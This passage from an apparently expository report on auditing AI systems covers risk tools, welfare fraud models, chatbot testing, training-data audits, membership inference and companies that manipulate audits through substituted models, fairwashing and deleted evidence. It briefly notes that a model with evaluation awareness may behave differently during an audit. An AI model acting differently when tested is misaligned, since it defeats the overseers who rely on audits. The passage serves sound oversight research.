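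An interviewer experienced in gender violence spoke to 31 women whom police had assessed between 2019 and 2021. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had never learned their risk rating. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another thought the score was the distance set by a restraining order. A migrant woman said that police in one city refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers accepted her complaint and the software rated her high-risk.

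The women came from the Ana Bella Foundation's network of survivors, so their answers cannot show how common these problems are among everyone who reports. But they do reveal errors that no test of the formula could find. If a frightened woman does not mention a threat, the officer marks it absent, and the software's result is wrong even though it added up the answers correctly.

The developers' own results are more favourable. They reported that a scale for predicting homicide, which the ministry added in 2019, could identify 84% of the cases that ended in homicide and 60% of those that did not. Eticas's register cannot be used to check this, because almost all the deaths in it occurred before the scale came into use.

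### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Journalists investigating welfare fraud systems in the Netherlands had much better access. Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and stopped in 2021 after outside criticism. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED*, describes a system with 315 inputs, trained on 12,707 earlier investigations.

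Because the reporters had the model itself, they could change one characteristic of a recipient and recalculate the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise it. The inputs also included caseworkers' subjective impressions, so a prejudice formed in an interview could later affect the score. These tests showed how the model scored people, but to measure the harm, an auditor would also need to know whom the city investigated because of a score and what the investigators found.

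Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems with a new model called Smart Check. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, draws on extensive access to the city's documents, results and staff. The model used 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. In early tests, it still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reduced the gap by giving the training examples different weights.

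The city then piloted the model on real applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam abandoned the project. It did not dispute the result, because its own pilot had produced it.

Smart Check had passed its fairness tests on past cases, and only the pilot revealed the new disparity. One possible reason is that caseworkers choose whom to investigate, so the people investigated in the past are not a random sample of applicants. A correction that balances errors among those people may not balance them among everyone who applies. A pilot that leaves the final decision to caseworkers allows an auditor to discover this before the model affects anyone's benefits. The auditor still needs some unflagged applications to be investigated in order to find the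 cases the model missed.

### Testing chatbots with real users

A chatbot's performance also depends on what its users tell it and what they do with the answer. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, then had to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any other source they liked.

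When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people who used other sources.

The conversations showed some of the reasons. Users left out important symptoms, and sometimes a model named the right condition but the user did not include it in the final answer. The team also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by a language model, but their results did not predict how real people would fare. Auditors who test chatbots with simulated users could therefore be misled, since a simulated patient may describe its symptoms more completely than a worried person would.

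The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Higher scores on medical exams would not show that they do, because the 2024 models already did well when tested without a human user. The participants were also acting out written cases, and someone in real pain might give more detail or be too distressed to give any.

### Do the scenarios cover enough of actual use?

No set of scenarios can include every situation, so an auditor has to estimate how much of real use the set leaves out. The auditor can list the main kinds of user, task and setting, and see which combinations have no test. For VioGén, one combination would be a migrant woman reporting to an officer without specialist training. Interviews with staff and affected people can add situations the auditor had not imagined.

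The auditor also needs to know how common each situation is. Suppose 95% of the questions to a health chatbot are routine and 5% are urgent, and that it gives harmful answers to 1% of the routine questions and 20% of the urgent ones:

overall rate = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 2%

An auditor would report a rate of 1% after testing only routine questions, and 10.5% after testing equal numbers of each kind. The main danger is not visible even in the correct average, so the auditor should also report the rate for each situation.

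Usage logs, the company's records of what people entered and what the system returned, can supply those shares. They can also show which threshold customers selected and how often staff overrode a result. Logs from police departments could have settled the argument about Amazon's face recognition.

With a random sample of logs, an auditor can estimate how much use still falls outside the scenarios. The auditor sorts the sampled conversations into kinds of situation and counts the kinds that appear only once. Under a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, that count divided by the sample size approximates the share of use that belongs to kinds the sample has missed:

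share missed ≈ situations seen once/conversations sampled

If 40 kinds of situation each appear only once in 1,000 conversations, about 4% of use is probably of kinds that the auditor has not seen. This estimate depends on how finely the auditor divides the situations, and it doesn't measure how harmful the unseen kinds are. A rare kind of conversation, such as one with a suicidal user, may deserve more tests than a common one.

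Companies hold these logs, which contain private conversations, and OpenMined proposes letting auditors query them through the remote system described earlier. It compares tests on invented cases to the laboratory stage of a drug trial, which cannot show whether patients get better. Logs alone don't fully capture how a system affects people either. For example, a film service can record what someone watched before bed but not whether they slept badly afterwards, so OpenMined wants auditors to be able to combine a company's logs with records held by others, such as hospitals.

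Logs also leave out people who never reach the system. In the homicide register, Eticas counted 347 women with no earlier police report, nearly three times the number who had reported. VioGén had never assessed the danger these women faced from their killers, so even complete access to its ratings would not have revealed their deaths.

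## Investigating the underlying data

An auditor examining a system's data may want to know what it contains, where it came from, whether the company had permission to use it, whom it represents, or who labelled it and how. These questions need different evidence, as the example of LAION-5B shows. LAION-5B is a public collection of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web.

The non-profit organisation LAION took the links in its LAION-5B collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers used parts of the collection to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. This origin is easy to establish, but knowing it did not tell anyone what the images showed. Checking an image and its caption does not establish permission either, because a harmless, accurately described photograph may be a private picture that somebody else posted. The collection represents people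 who appear on the web rather than people in general, and over 2 billion of its images have English captions.

The labels are "alt text", the descriptions that web authors attach to images for people who cannot see them. LAION used a model to discard captions that did not seem to match their images, but this does not remove abusive captions that match their images. Human labellers can also introduce errors. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found racial bias in every hate-speech dataset it examined. Classifiers trained on those datasets were substantially more likely to label tweets in African-American English as abusive.

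### Searching an open dataset

Anyone can download an open dataset, but one with billions of entries is too large to check by hand. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane and Prabhu examined LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset, and found rape, pornography and racist slurs in its images and captions. These examples prove that the dataset contains such material, but not how common it is.

To measure that, Birhane and colleagues later sampled 100,000 entries from each of the 160 files that make up LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They ran the captions, 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, through pysentimiento, a classifier that scores text for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. They then counted the captions that scored above 0.5 on any of the three. The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, with 95% confidence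 intervals of a few thousandths of a percentage point either side.

Those intervals account for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. At rates this low, if the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 1,000, those errors would make up about a third of the flagged captions. One caption that scored 0.90 for hatefulness was a headline about government spending and illegal immigrants, which some readers would call political rhetoric. The comparison between the datasets is more reliable than either rate if the classifier errs equally often on both.

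Birhane and colleagues conclude that hateful content increases with scale. But LAION also relaxed its test of whether captions matched images when it built the larger dataset, so the looser filter may explain some of the increase. Their warning about extrapolation holds either way, because the rate in LAION-400M implied at most 7.1 million hateful captions in LAION-2B-en, whereas the direct sample of LAION-2B-en implied at least 7.9 million. They also found that LAION's safety label, which a classifier assigned from the image alone, missed abusive captions attached to inoffensive pictures.

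Random sampling is a poor way to find something much rarer. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Researchers may not lawfully go looking for such images themselves, so Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, relied on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, while a perceptual hash still matches after small alterations. Thiel described the procedure in an interview, Hendrix's *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023):

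1. Take the entries that LAION's own filter rated most likely to be unsafe, and send their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares perceptual hashes with those of known abuse images.
2. Pass the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view them, to remove false alarms.
3. Search the dataset for entries that resemble the confirmed ones, and check those with PhotoDNA too.
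4. Run a classifier on images without a match to look for material that no list contains, and have the Canadian centre check the highest scores.
5. Compare the cryptographic hashes stored in the dataset with a list held by a US child protection organisation.

The search produced 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. A random sample of 16 million entries, the size Birhane and colleagues used, would have contained about three of the validated instances. Because Thiel searched where the material was most likely to be, the results give a minimum count, not a rate. About 30% of the links checked were already dead, but developers could have downloaded those images before the links died. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times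 as high.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. Publishing a corrected version was difficult, because anyone could have compared it with the old one to obtain a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries. LAION (2024) reports that it checked the collection against 16.2 million hashes from child protection organisations, removed 2,236 matching links and released the remaining 5.5 billion pairs as Re-LAION-5B. For privacy reasons, it also removed links to children's personal information that Human Rights Watch had reported.

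LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes much higher estimates. But it is an upper bound only for material that the organisations already knew about and that matched exactly. The check would have missed an image nobody had reported, or a known one that somebody had resized. Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models already trained on it, and Thiel believes most of the harm lies in those models.

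### Testing a closed model for a particular item

Most leading developers do not publish their training data. An auditor who has the model but not the data can use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data.

The test relies on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an item. For a passage of *n* words:

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*

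Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. Training lowers the model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest test treats any item with a low loss as part of the training set. But a predictable passage has a low loss even if it wasn't in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this test on an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable.

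Their own method judges each item against what would be normal for that item:

1. Train many "shadow" models of the same type as the target, half with the item in their training data and half without.
2. Record each shadow model's loss on the item, and fit one bell curve to each half.
3. Measure the target model's loss on the item and calculate the likelihood ratio:

   Λ = likelihood of this loss if trained with the item/likelihood if trained without it

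4. Flag the item if Λ exceeds a threshold, set so that only a small fixed share of non-members, such as 1%, would exceed it.

Suppose models trained without a passage have an average loss of 3.0 on it, models trained with it average 2.6, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target's loss is 2.5, Λ is about 20. At a 1% false-positive rate, the auditor flags any loss below about 2.53, so this passage counts as a member. The same threshold would miss about 63% of true members with these two curves. (Carlini and colleagues first convert the loss to a scale on which it follows a bell curve more closely.)

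A ratio of 20 does not mean that the odds are 20 to 1 that the developer used the passage. That also depends on how many of the candidates are members to begin with. Take a test that catches 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and apply it to 10,000 documents of which 100, or 1%, are members:

members flagged = 0.20 × 100 = 20

non-members flagged = 0.01 × 9,900 = 99

share of findings that are right = 20/(20 + 99) ≈ 17%

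If only 1% of the documents were members, meaning they were in the training data, about five out of six accusations would be false, whereas 95% would be correct if half the documents were members. Even with 1% members, 67% of accusations would be correct if the auditor could cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% and still catch 20% of the members. Carlini and colleagues therefore judge tests by how many members they catch at a very low false-positive rate. At 0.1%, their method caught 8.4% of members for an image classifier and 1.4% for a small language model.

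### Why the test often fails on language models

Training hundreds of shadow copies of a large language model would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper tests. Many seemed to work because they were evaluated on flawed benchmarks, in which the members were older documents than the non-members. Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could beat the published tests on several such benchmarks without using the model.

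Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, designed an experiment that removed this flaw. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the chosen documents added to the training data. They could compare the result with the institute's original model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents, a comparison that a real auditor would not have.

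Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, each inserted once. Without a comparison model, the best test had an AUROC of 0.566, where 0.50 is chance. With the ideal comparison model, the AUROC rose to 0.767, but the team's main test identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If 5% of candidates were members, about 17% of the documents it flagged would be members.

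When the researchers set a separate threshold for each source, the same test detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of full-length scientific papers. Repetition raised the detection rate from about 6% for papers inserted once to 79% for those inserted eight times, though these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. After later training, documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect. The model is small, and larger ones may retain more.

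In the same experiment, papers that the team had held out also became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar papers. That increase was nearly twice the further increase from inserting a paper. An auditor without comparable held-out papers could therefore mistake training on the subject for training on a particular text. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already described how an audited company could use this weakness in court. The company could run the auditor's test on items very similar to the disputed one that were never in the training data, and show the judge that the test wrongly identifies those as training data too.

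### Can membership inference prove anything?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests will not solve the problem for commercial models. To state a false-positive rate, the accuser has to know how the model would have behaved if the developer had left the data in question out of training. Outsiders cannot retrain the model to find out, and the usual substitutes for retraining are all flawed.

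Documents published after the model's training data ends are certain to be non-members, but they mention newer events and may differ in style. Documents from just before and just after that date are more alike, but comparing them tests only a narrow period, and the developer may have collected that source much earlier. A third approach is to compare a published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues challenge this with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and was as likely to pick "Leo Osborne" as "Harry Potter". A model trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites. Authors who sued OpenAI faced the same difficulty when they pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books.

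The argument is weaker when a developer publishes its data and training method, because an auditor could then train a good comparison model. But the auditor could simply search the data instead. For a closed model, a positive result is a reason to demand records, but it is too weak to replace them.

Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence, all of which avoid having to guess how the model would otherwise have behaved.

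**Marker texts.** Before publishing a page, its owner picks one string at random from a large set and hides it in the page's code. Once the model is available, the owner ranks every string in the set by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the chosen string, that string is no more likely than any other to come near the top:

false-positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of possible strings and *k* is the lowest rank that the owner will accept as proof. With 1,000 possible strings, requiring the chosen one to be among the ten with the lowest losses gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The owner also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide, and must have planted the string before the developer collected the page. A developer's cleaning software may remove hidden text, and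 a string that appears only once may have too little effect on the model to detect.

**Watermarks.** A publisher can instead spread the marker through ordinary prose by slightly favouring words from a secret, randomly chosen list. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too. Zhang and colleagues report that this preference was detectable when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark.

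**Verbatim extraction.** If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long, unpredictable passage, this shows that the model learned it from some copy, since coincidence is implausible. The copy need not have been the owner's, because other sites may have quoted or pirated the passage. A common guideline for the passage's length is at least 50 tokens (words or word fragments), or two to three sentences. Claimants in several copyright cases have relied on such evidence. Failure to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the model was not trained on it, because models are most likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their data, and most documents do not appear that often.

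Testing a whole collection is a fourth option, because weak evidence from many documents adds up. In the OLMo experiment, inserting a document raised its score relative to its partner's by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect:

pairs needed ≈ ((1.64 + 0.84)/0.71)² ≈ 12.2, or 13 in practice

The number depends heavily on the comparison model.

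| Comparison model | AUROC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Same training without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |
| Same method and data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Published version from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Banaei and colleagues stress that 13 arbitrary documents would not be enough. Their documents came in matched pairs, and a coin flip had decided which one of each pair to hold back. A newspaper has no unpublished counterparts for the articles in its archive, but it could create them for future articles by writing two versions of each and publishing one at random. Zhang and colleagues' objection would still apply if other sites quoted the published version.

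### Court inspection and disclosure laws

An auditor with outside-the-box access to the data can look up an item instead of inferring that it is there. Copyright claimants in the United States have obtained such access through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, brought by authors, the parties agreed in 2024 that the claimants' reviewers could inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access. In the *New York Times* case, lawyers searched the data on machines OpenAI provided. OpenAI's engineers erased some of the search results in November 2024, apparently by accident, and the newspaper's team had to repeat the work.

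Discovery can also uncover how a company acquired its data, which no test of a model can do. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in 2025 that training on the claimants' books was fair use, but that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library from pirated copies. The company had downloaded more than 7 million of them, and later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Discovery is a poor substitute for a general audit, though, because it covers only what is relevant to the claim, confidentiality orders keep most of the material from the public, and a case about one model may not cover its successors.

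Disclosure laws cover more companies but require much less detail. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, they must name large public datasets and describe other sources, including licensed, user and synthetic data. They must also list the top 10% of scraped domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies may list fewer. A large publisher may therefore find its site on the list when a small one does not, but neither will learn which pages the developer used. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

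California's law AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to the state's residents since 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists what the law's 12 topics include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how many data points they contain
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include copyrighted or personal information
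- how the developer cleaned them
- when it collected them, and whether it is still collecting

Developers have to provide only a "high-level" summary. OpenAI's summary lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, and xAI's is similarly general. An illustrator could learn that a company used public internet data but not whether it used a particular drawing.

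xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block California's AB 2013, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the court accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified its own specifically enough. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own, and according to a legislative analysis, the state would likely enforce it through its unfair competition law.

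A disclosure is most useful to an adversarial auditor when it is specific enough to be proven wrong. If a company says it stopped collecting data in a given month, for example, a publisher could plant marker texts after that date and test whether the model had learned them. A statement that the company used "public internet data" is too vague for any audit to contradict.

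## When the audited company can shape the evidence

An auditor gets much of the evidence from the audited company. The company runs the system that answers the auditor's queries, and it also explains the system's decisions, selects samples and keeps the records. Any of this evidence can misrepresent the system people actually use, through deceit or an honest mistake.

The usual precedent is Volkswagen, which installed software in its diesel cars that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut nitrogen oxide output during the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University tested cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and found that two Volkswagen models emitted far more than the legal limit. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) uses the scandal to argue that researchers should stop assuming that an audited AI system answers truthfully. An AI company may not need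 to detect the test, because current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025).

### Substituted models, selected samples and faulty records

In April 2025 Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. An experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation had earned that place. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. Meta had mentioned the tuning in a note, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer. Both rankings were genuine, so checking the votes would not have exposed the problem, and an auditor also has to check that the version tested is the version released.

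Substitution can also happen after release. Many customers reach language models through other companies' services, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies services that secretly run a different model than the one they bill for. The substitute may be a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely and costs less to run. Even without substitution, a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, may behave differently during an audit.

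A company can also remove whatever the auditor is going to look for. Meta runs a public library of advertisements, which regulators search for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scam advertisements they returned. The regulators' results therefore made the platform look cleaner than it was. Regulators could have detected this by searching for new terms or by collecting the advertisements that ordinary users saw.

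Fairness tests have a similar weakness when the company supplies the sample. Le Merrer and Tredan describe work by Fukuchi and colleagues, who showed that a company could select a sample that passes the test and that an auditor cannot distinguish from one drawn honestly, even if the auditor knows the true distribution of the data. It is safest for the auditor to draw the sample. An auditor who can't do so needs to know how the company drew it. But auditors interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) said that companies often left out or only partly disclosed their sampling methods, the origin of their data and the model version.

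Records can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. Through a partnership called Social Science One, Facebook gave researchers a large dataset on how its users interacted with web links. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content and found that their figures did not match. The dataset omitted about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leanings the company could not detect. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, but researchers had already published work based on the data. Researchers who examined only the dataset could easily overlook the omission, because it contained no rows for the missing users.

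### Explanations that do not match decisions

Some companies explain their system's decisions without giving auditors access to the model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a rejected applicant, "you would have received the loan if your income were twice as high". The explanation may be true, but it hides that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough.

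Fairwashing means giving an auditor evidence that makes an unfair system look fair. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues tested how far a company could do this with explanations. They trained a complex model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then searched for short lists of if-then rules that imitated it but treated men and women more equally. The model had a demographic parity gap of 0.13, while the best list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people and had a gap of 0.058. They also tested explanations of individual decisions. For each of 2,634 women the model had rejected, they found a list that gave the same decision and showed no gap among similar people.

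An auditor who can query the model should therefore measure the gap in its decisions, not in the explanation. The danger is greatest when the explanation is the only evidence. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading explanations created for one group of people also worked for people outside it, which makes them harder to detect. They propose calculating the range of unfairness among all the explanations that closely imitate a model. If that range is wide, a fair-looking explanation is weak evidence that the model is fair.

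A person who receives only one explanation cannot check it. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They prove that for any single decision, there is a rule that ignores the protected characteristic and gives the same result. The person turned away is wearing the shoes the bouncer blames, and cannot see how he treats anyone else.

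An auditor who can see more than one decision can look for an "incoherent pair", two people who are the same in every legitimate respect but receive opposite decisions. One such pair proves that the system uses a characteristic the company left out of its explanation. This method applies the paired test from housing research to checking an explanation.

Such pairs can be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks to assess credit risk from the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They then replaced four of a customer's characteristics, including age and sex, with those of another customer. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only the field that combined sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. They estimated that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent pair if the system discriminated.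 These estimates look high, since the average rates imply about 106 and 1,700. An auditor with automated access could test either number of pairs, but a rejected applicant could not, and a company could block both by limiting queries.

### Models that change after the audit

A company may answer an audit honestly and then replace the model, a risk that Yan and Zhang's adaptive method was designed to limit. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to without contradicting its recorded answers:

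| gap of the new model − auditor's estimate | ≤ ε

Here ε is the permitted error. The company has to keep its recorded answers the same because the auditor can repeat the old queries.

The guarantee depends on the kind of model. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a company's models can fit any pattern of decisions, no way of choosing queries protects against manipulation better than random sampling. With such a model, an auditor can't infer the decision on one applicant from the decision on another. In experiments with popular types of model, the more flexible ones were harder to audit robustly.

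Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access. Le Merrer and Tredan agree that auditors need to know more about the model, but warn that each disclosure an audit relies on gives the company another chance to mislead. Yan and Zhang's method, for instance, requires the company to declare truthfully what family of models it uses. Le Merrer and Tredan therefore want auditors to rely on as few disclosures as possible and to have legal means of verifying them.

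### What the auditor knows beforehand

A manipulation-proof audit offers no protection if the company gives false answers during the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied whether an auditor could detect this by including cases with known correct answers. A company that alters its decisions to make them look fair may get more of these cases wrong than a company that answers honestly.

The auditor must keep its test cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows exactly what the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. An auditor who relies on a public dataset therefore has no protection against this manipulation.

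Secret cases help, but not always enough. In experiments with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, a company could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, because honest models make mistakes too. They disagreed with the known answers in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so an auditor who treated every disagreement as manipulation would accuse honest companies. Models are accurate at recognising whether someone is smiling, and on that task the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor used more cases, up to 5,000. In the other three experiments, some of the gap remained hidden.

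The theory also implies that this method cannot detect the manipulation if the auditor's own cases show no gap between groups, because altering unfair answers to look fair brings them closer to those in the auditor's cases.

### Comparing the audited and public versions

An auditor who suspects that the company has supplied a different version for the audit can send the same inputs to that version and to the public product. Because the company may recognise the auditor's account, ordinary users can submit the public queries from their own accounts.

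Suppose that the two versions give different answers to 2% of inputs, and that each version always gives the same answer to the same input. If the auditor draws 150 inputs at random:

chance of finding a difference = 1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

One difference proves that the versions are not identical, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. If all 150 answers match, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the versions differ on less than 2% of inputs. Ruling out a difference on 0.1% of inputs with the same confidence would take about 3,000 matching answers.

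The auditor can use fewer queries by testing where a difference is most likely. If all the differences fall within one-tenth of inputs, such as applications from a particular group, the versions differ on 20% of those inputs. Fourteen matched queries from that group would have about a 95% chance of exposing a difference.

The calculation changes for chatbots, which often give different answers to the same question. The auditor first has to measure how often the public version disagrees with itself. Suppose its answers to repeated questions differ in 5% of cases, and the answers of the audited and public versions differ in 7%. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the extra 2 points:

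pairs of each kind ≈ (1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93)/0.02² ≈ 1,730

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) applies a similar idea to relays, services that pass customers' requests on to language models. The auditor builds a statistical fingerprint of the claimed model from a trusted source, then tests whether the relay's answers are consistent with it. The study uses 16 models and includes relays that substitute another model for only some requests. These relays are harder to catch because fewer of their answers change. If a relay sends a quarter of its requests to a model that would answer 8% of them differently, only 2% of the relay's answers change.

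An auditor using matched queries needs only the outputs, because there is a second version to compare them with. Without a second version, the auditor may need access to the model's internals, as Goyal and colleagues found.

### Cross-checking sources

An auditor can compare records as well as answers. Some platforms give researchers data through an API, and an auditor can check that it matches what users see on the website, as it should. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) cites such comparisons for TikTok and Meta, both of which revealed discrepancies that nobody could have seen in the API data alone. The paper argues that if the two sources should be identical, any discrepancy would immediately signal intentional manipulation.

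That goes too far, as Facebook's faulty dataset shows. Some products also work differently through an API without any attempt to mislead auditors. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) examined product recommendations from AI systems and found that their APIs and consumer interfaces differed in which websites they cited and whether they displayed sources. An auditor who finds a discrepancy should therefore ask the company for an explanation and wait for the answer before alleging deceit.

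The two sources can also differ because they cover different periods. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues note that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a study of political polarisation in 2020.

Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence when both come from the audited company. Giglietto could find the error because two Facebook publications disagreed. If both had left out the same users, they would have matched. A panel of volunteers who record what they see would not share that error, although the panel may not represent all users.

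### Keeping the queries secret

A company that knows which cases the auditor will examine needs to change very few answers. In an audit of 400 cases divided equally between two groups, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate that two altered answers could hide one percentage point of the demographic parity gap. They propose hiding the auditor's sample within a larger set of cases:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large, representative set of cases.
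2. The company records its system's decision on every case and commits to the list, so that it cannot change a decision later.
3. The auditor chooses cases at random and looks up only those decisions. An encryption method called private information retrieval prevents the company from learning which ones.
4. The auditor compares some of the decisions with answers from another source, such as the public product.

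The last step is what exposes false answers. If the company has altered *m* of *n* decisions and the auditor makes *k* comparisons:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)ᵏ

Here *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a case the auditor can check. The matched-query example above uses the same calculation, with *q* = 1 and 2% of answers altered.

Godinot and colleagues applied the formula to a model trained on ProPublica's COMPAS data, assuming that the company wanted to hide half of a 16-point racial gap. With 50 comparisons, the auditor would detect the manipulation 68% of the time if the company knew the sample and 90% if it did not. The 90% figure is probably too high because it assumes the company would alter enough answers to pass the audit reliably, but fewer might also be enough.

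The method helps little when one group is small. In a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up about 8% of cases, 50 comparisons raised the chance of detection from 1.5% to only 2.8%. Lookups are fast enough to be practical, taking about 0.12 seconds per entry in a one-gigabyte database. But the company knows the whole set of cases and could still behave differently on anything outside it.

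### Signed commitments

A company can commit to a model by publishing a cryptographic hash of its weights, with a digital signature to show who published it. The hash does not reveal the weights, but an auditor who later receives them can recalculate the hash to check that they are the ones the company committed to.

Committing to a hash of the model would make it harder for a company to enter one version in a ranking and release another. But the hash alone doesn't show which model is answering customers. If the company also signs each answer together with the hash, customers have a record that the company cannot later deny, although the signature doesn't prove that the committed model produced the answer.

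An auditor also cannot learn from a commitment which models the company rejected. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a company that trains many models and submits the one that best suits its purposes. An auditor with the code and training data could repeat the training and get the same model, yet find no sign of the selection. One remedy is for the company to pre-register how it will train and choose its model. The auditor can then compare that plan with the code and data.

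### What a zero-knowledge proof can establish

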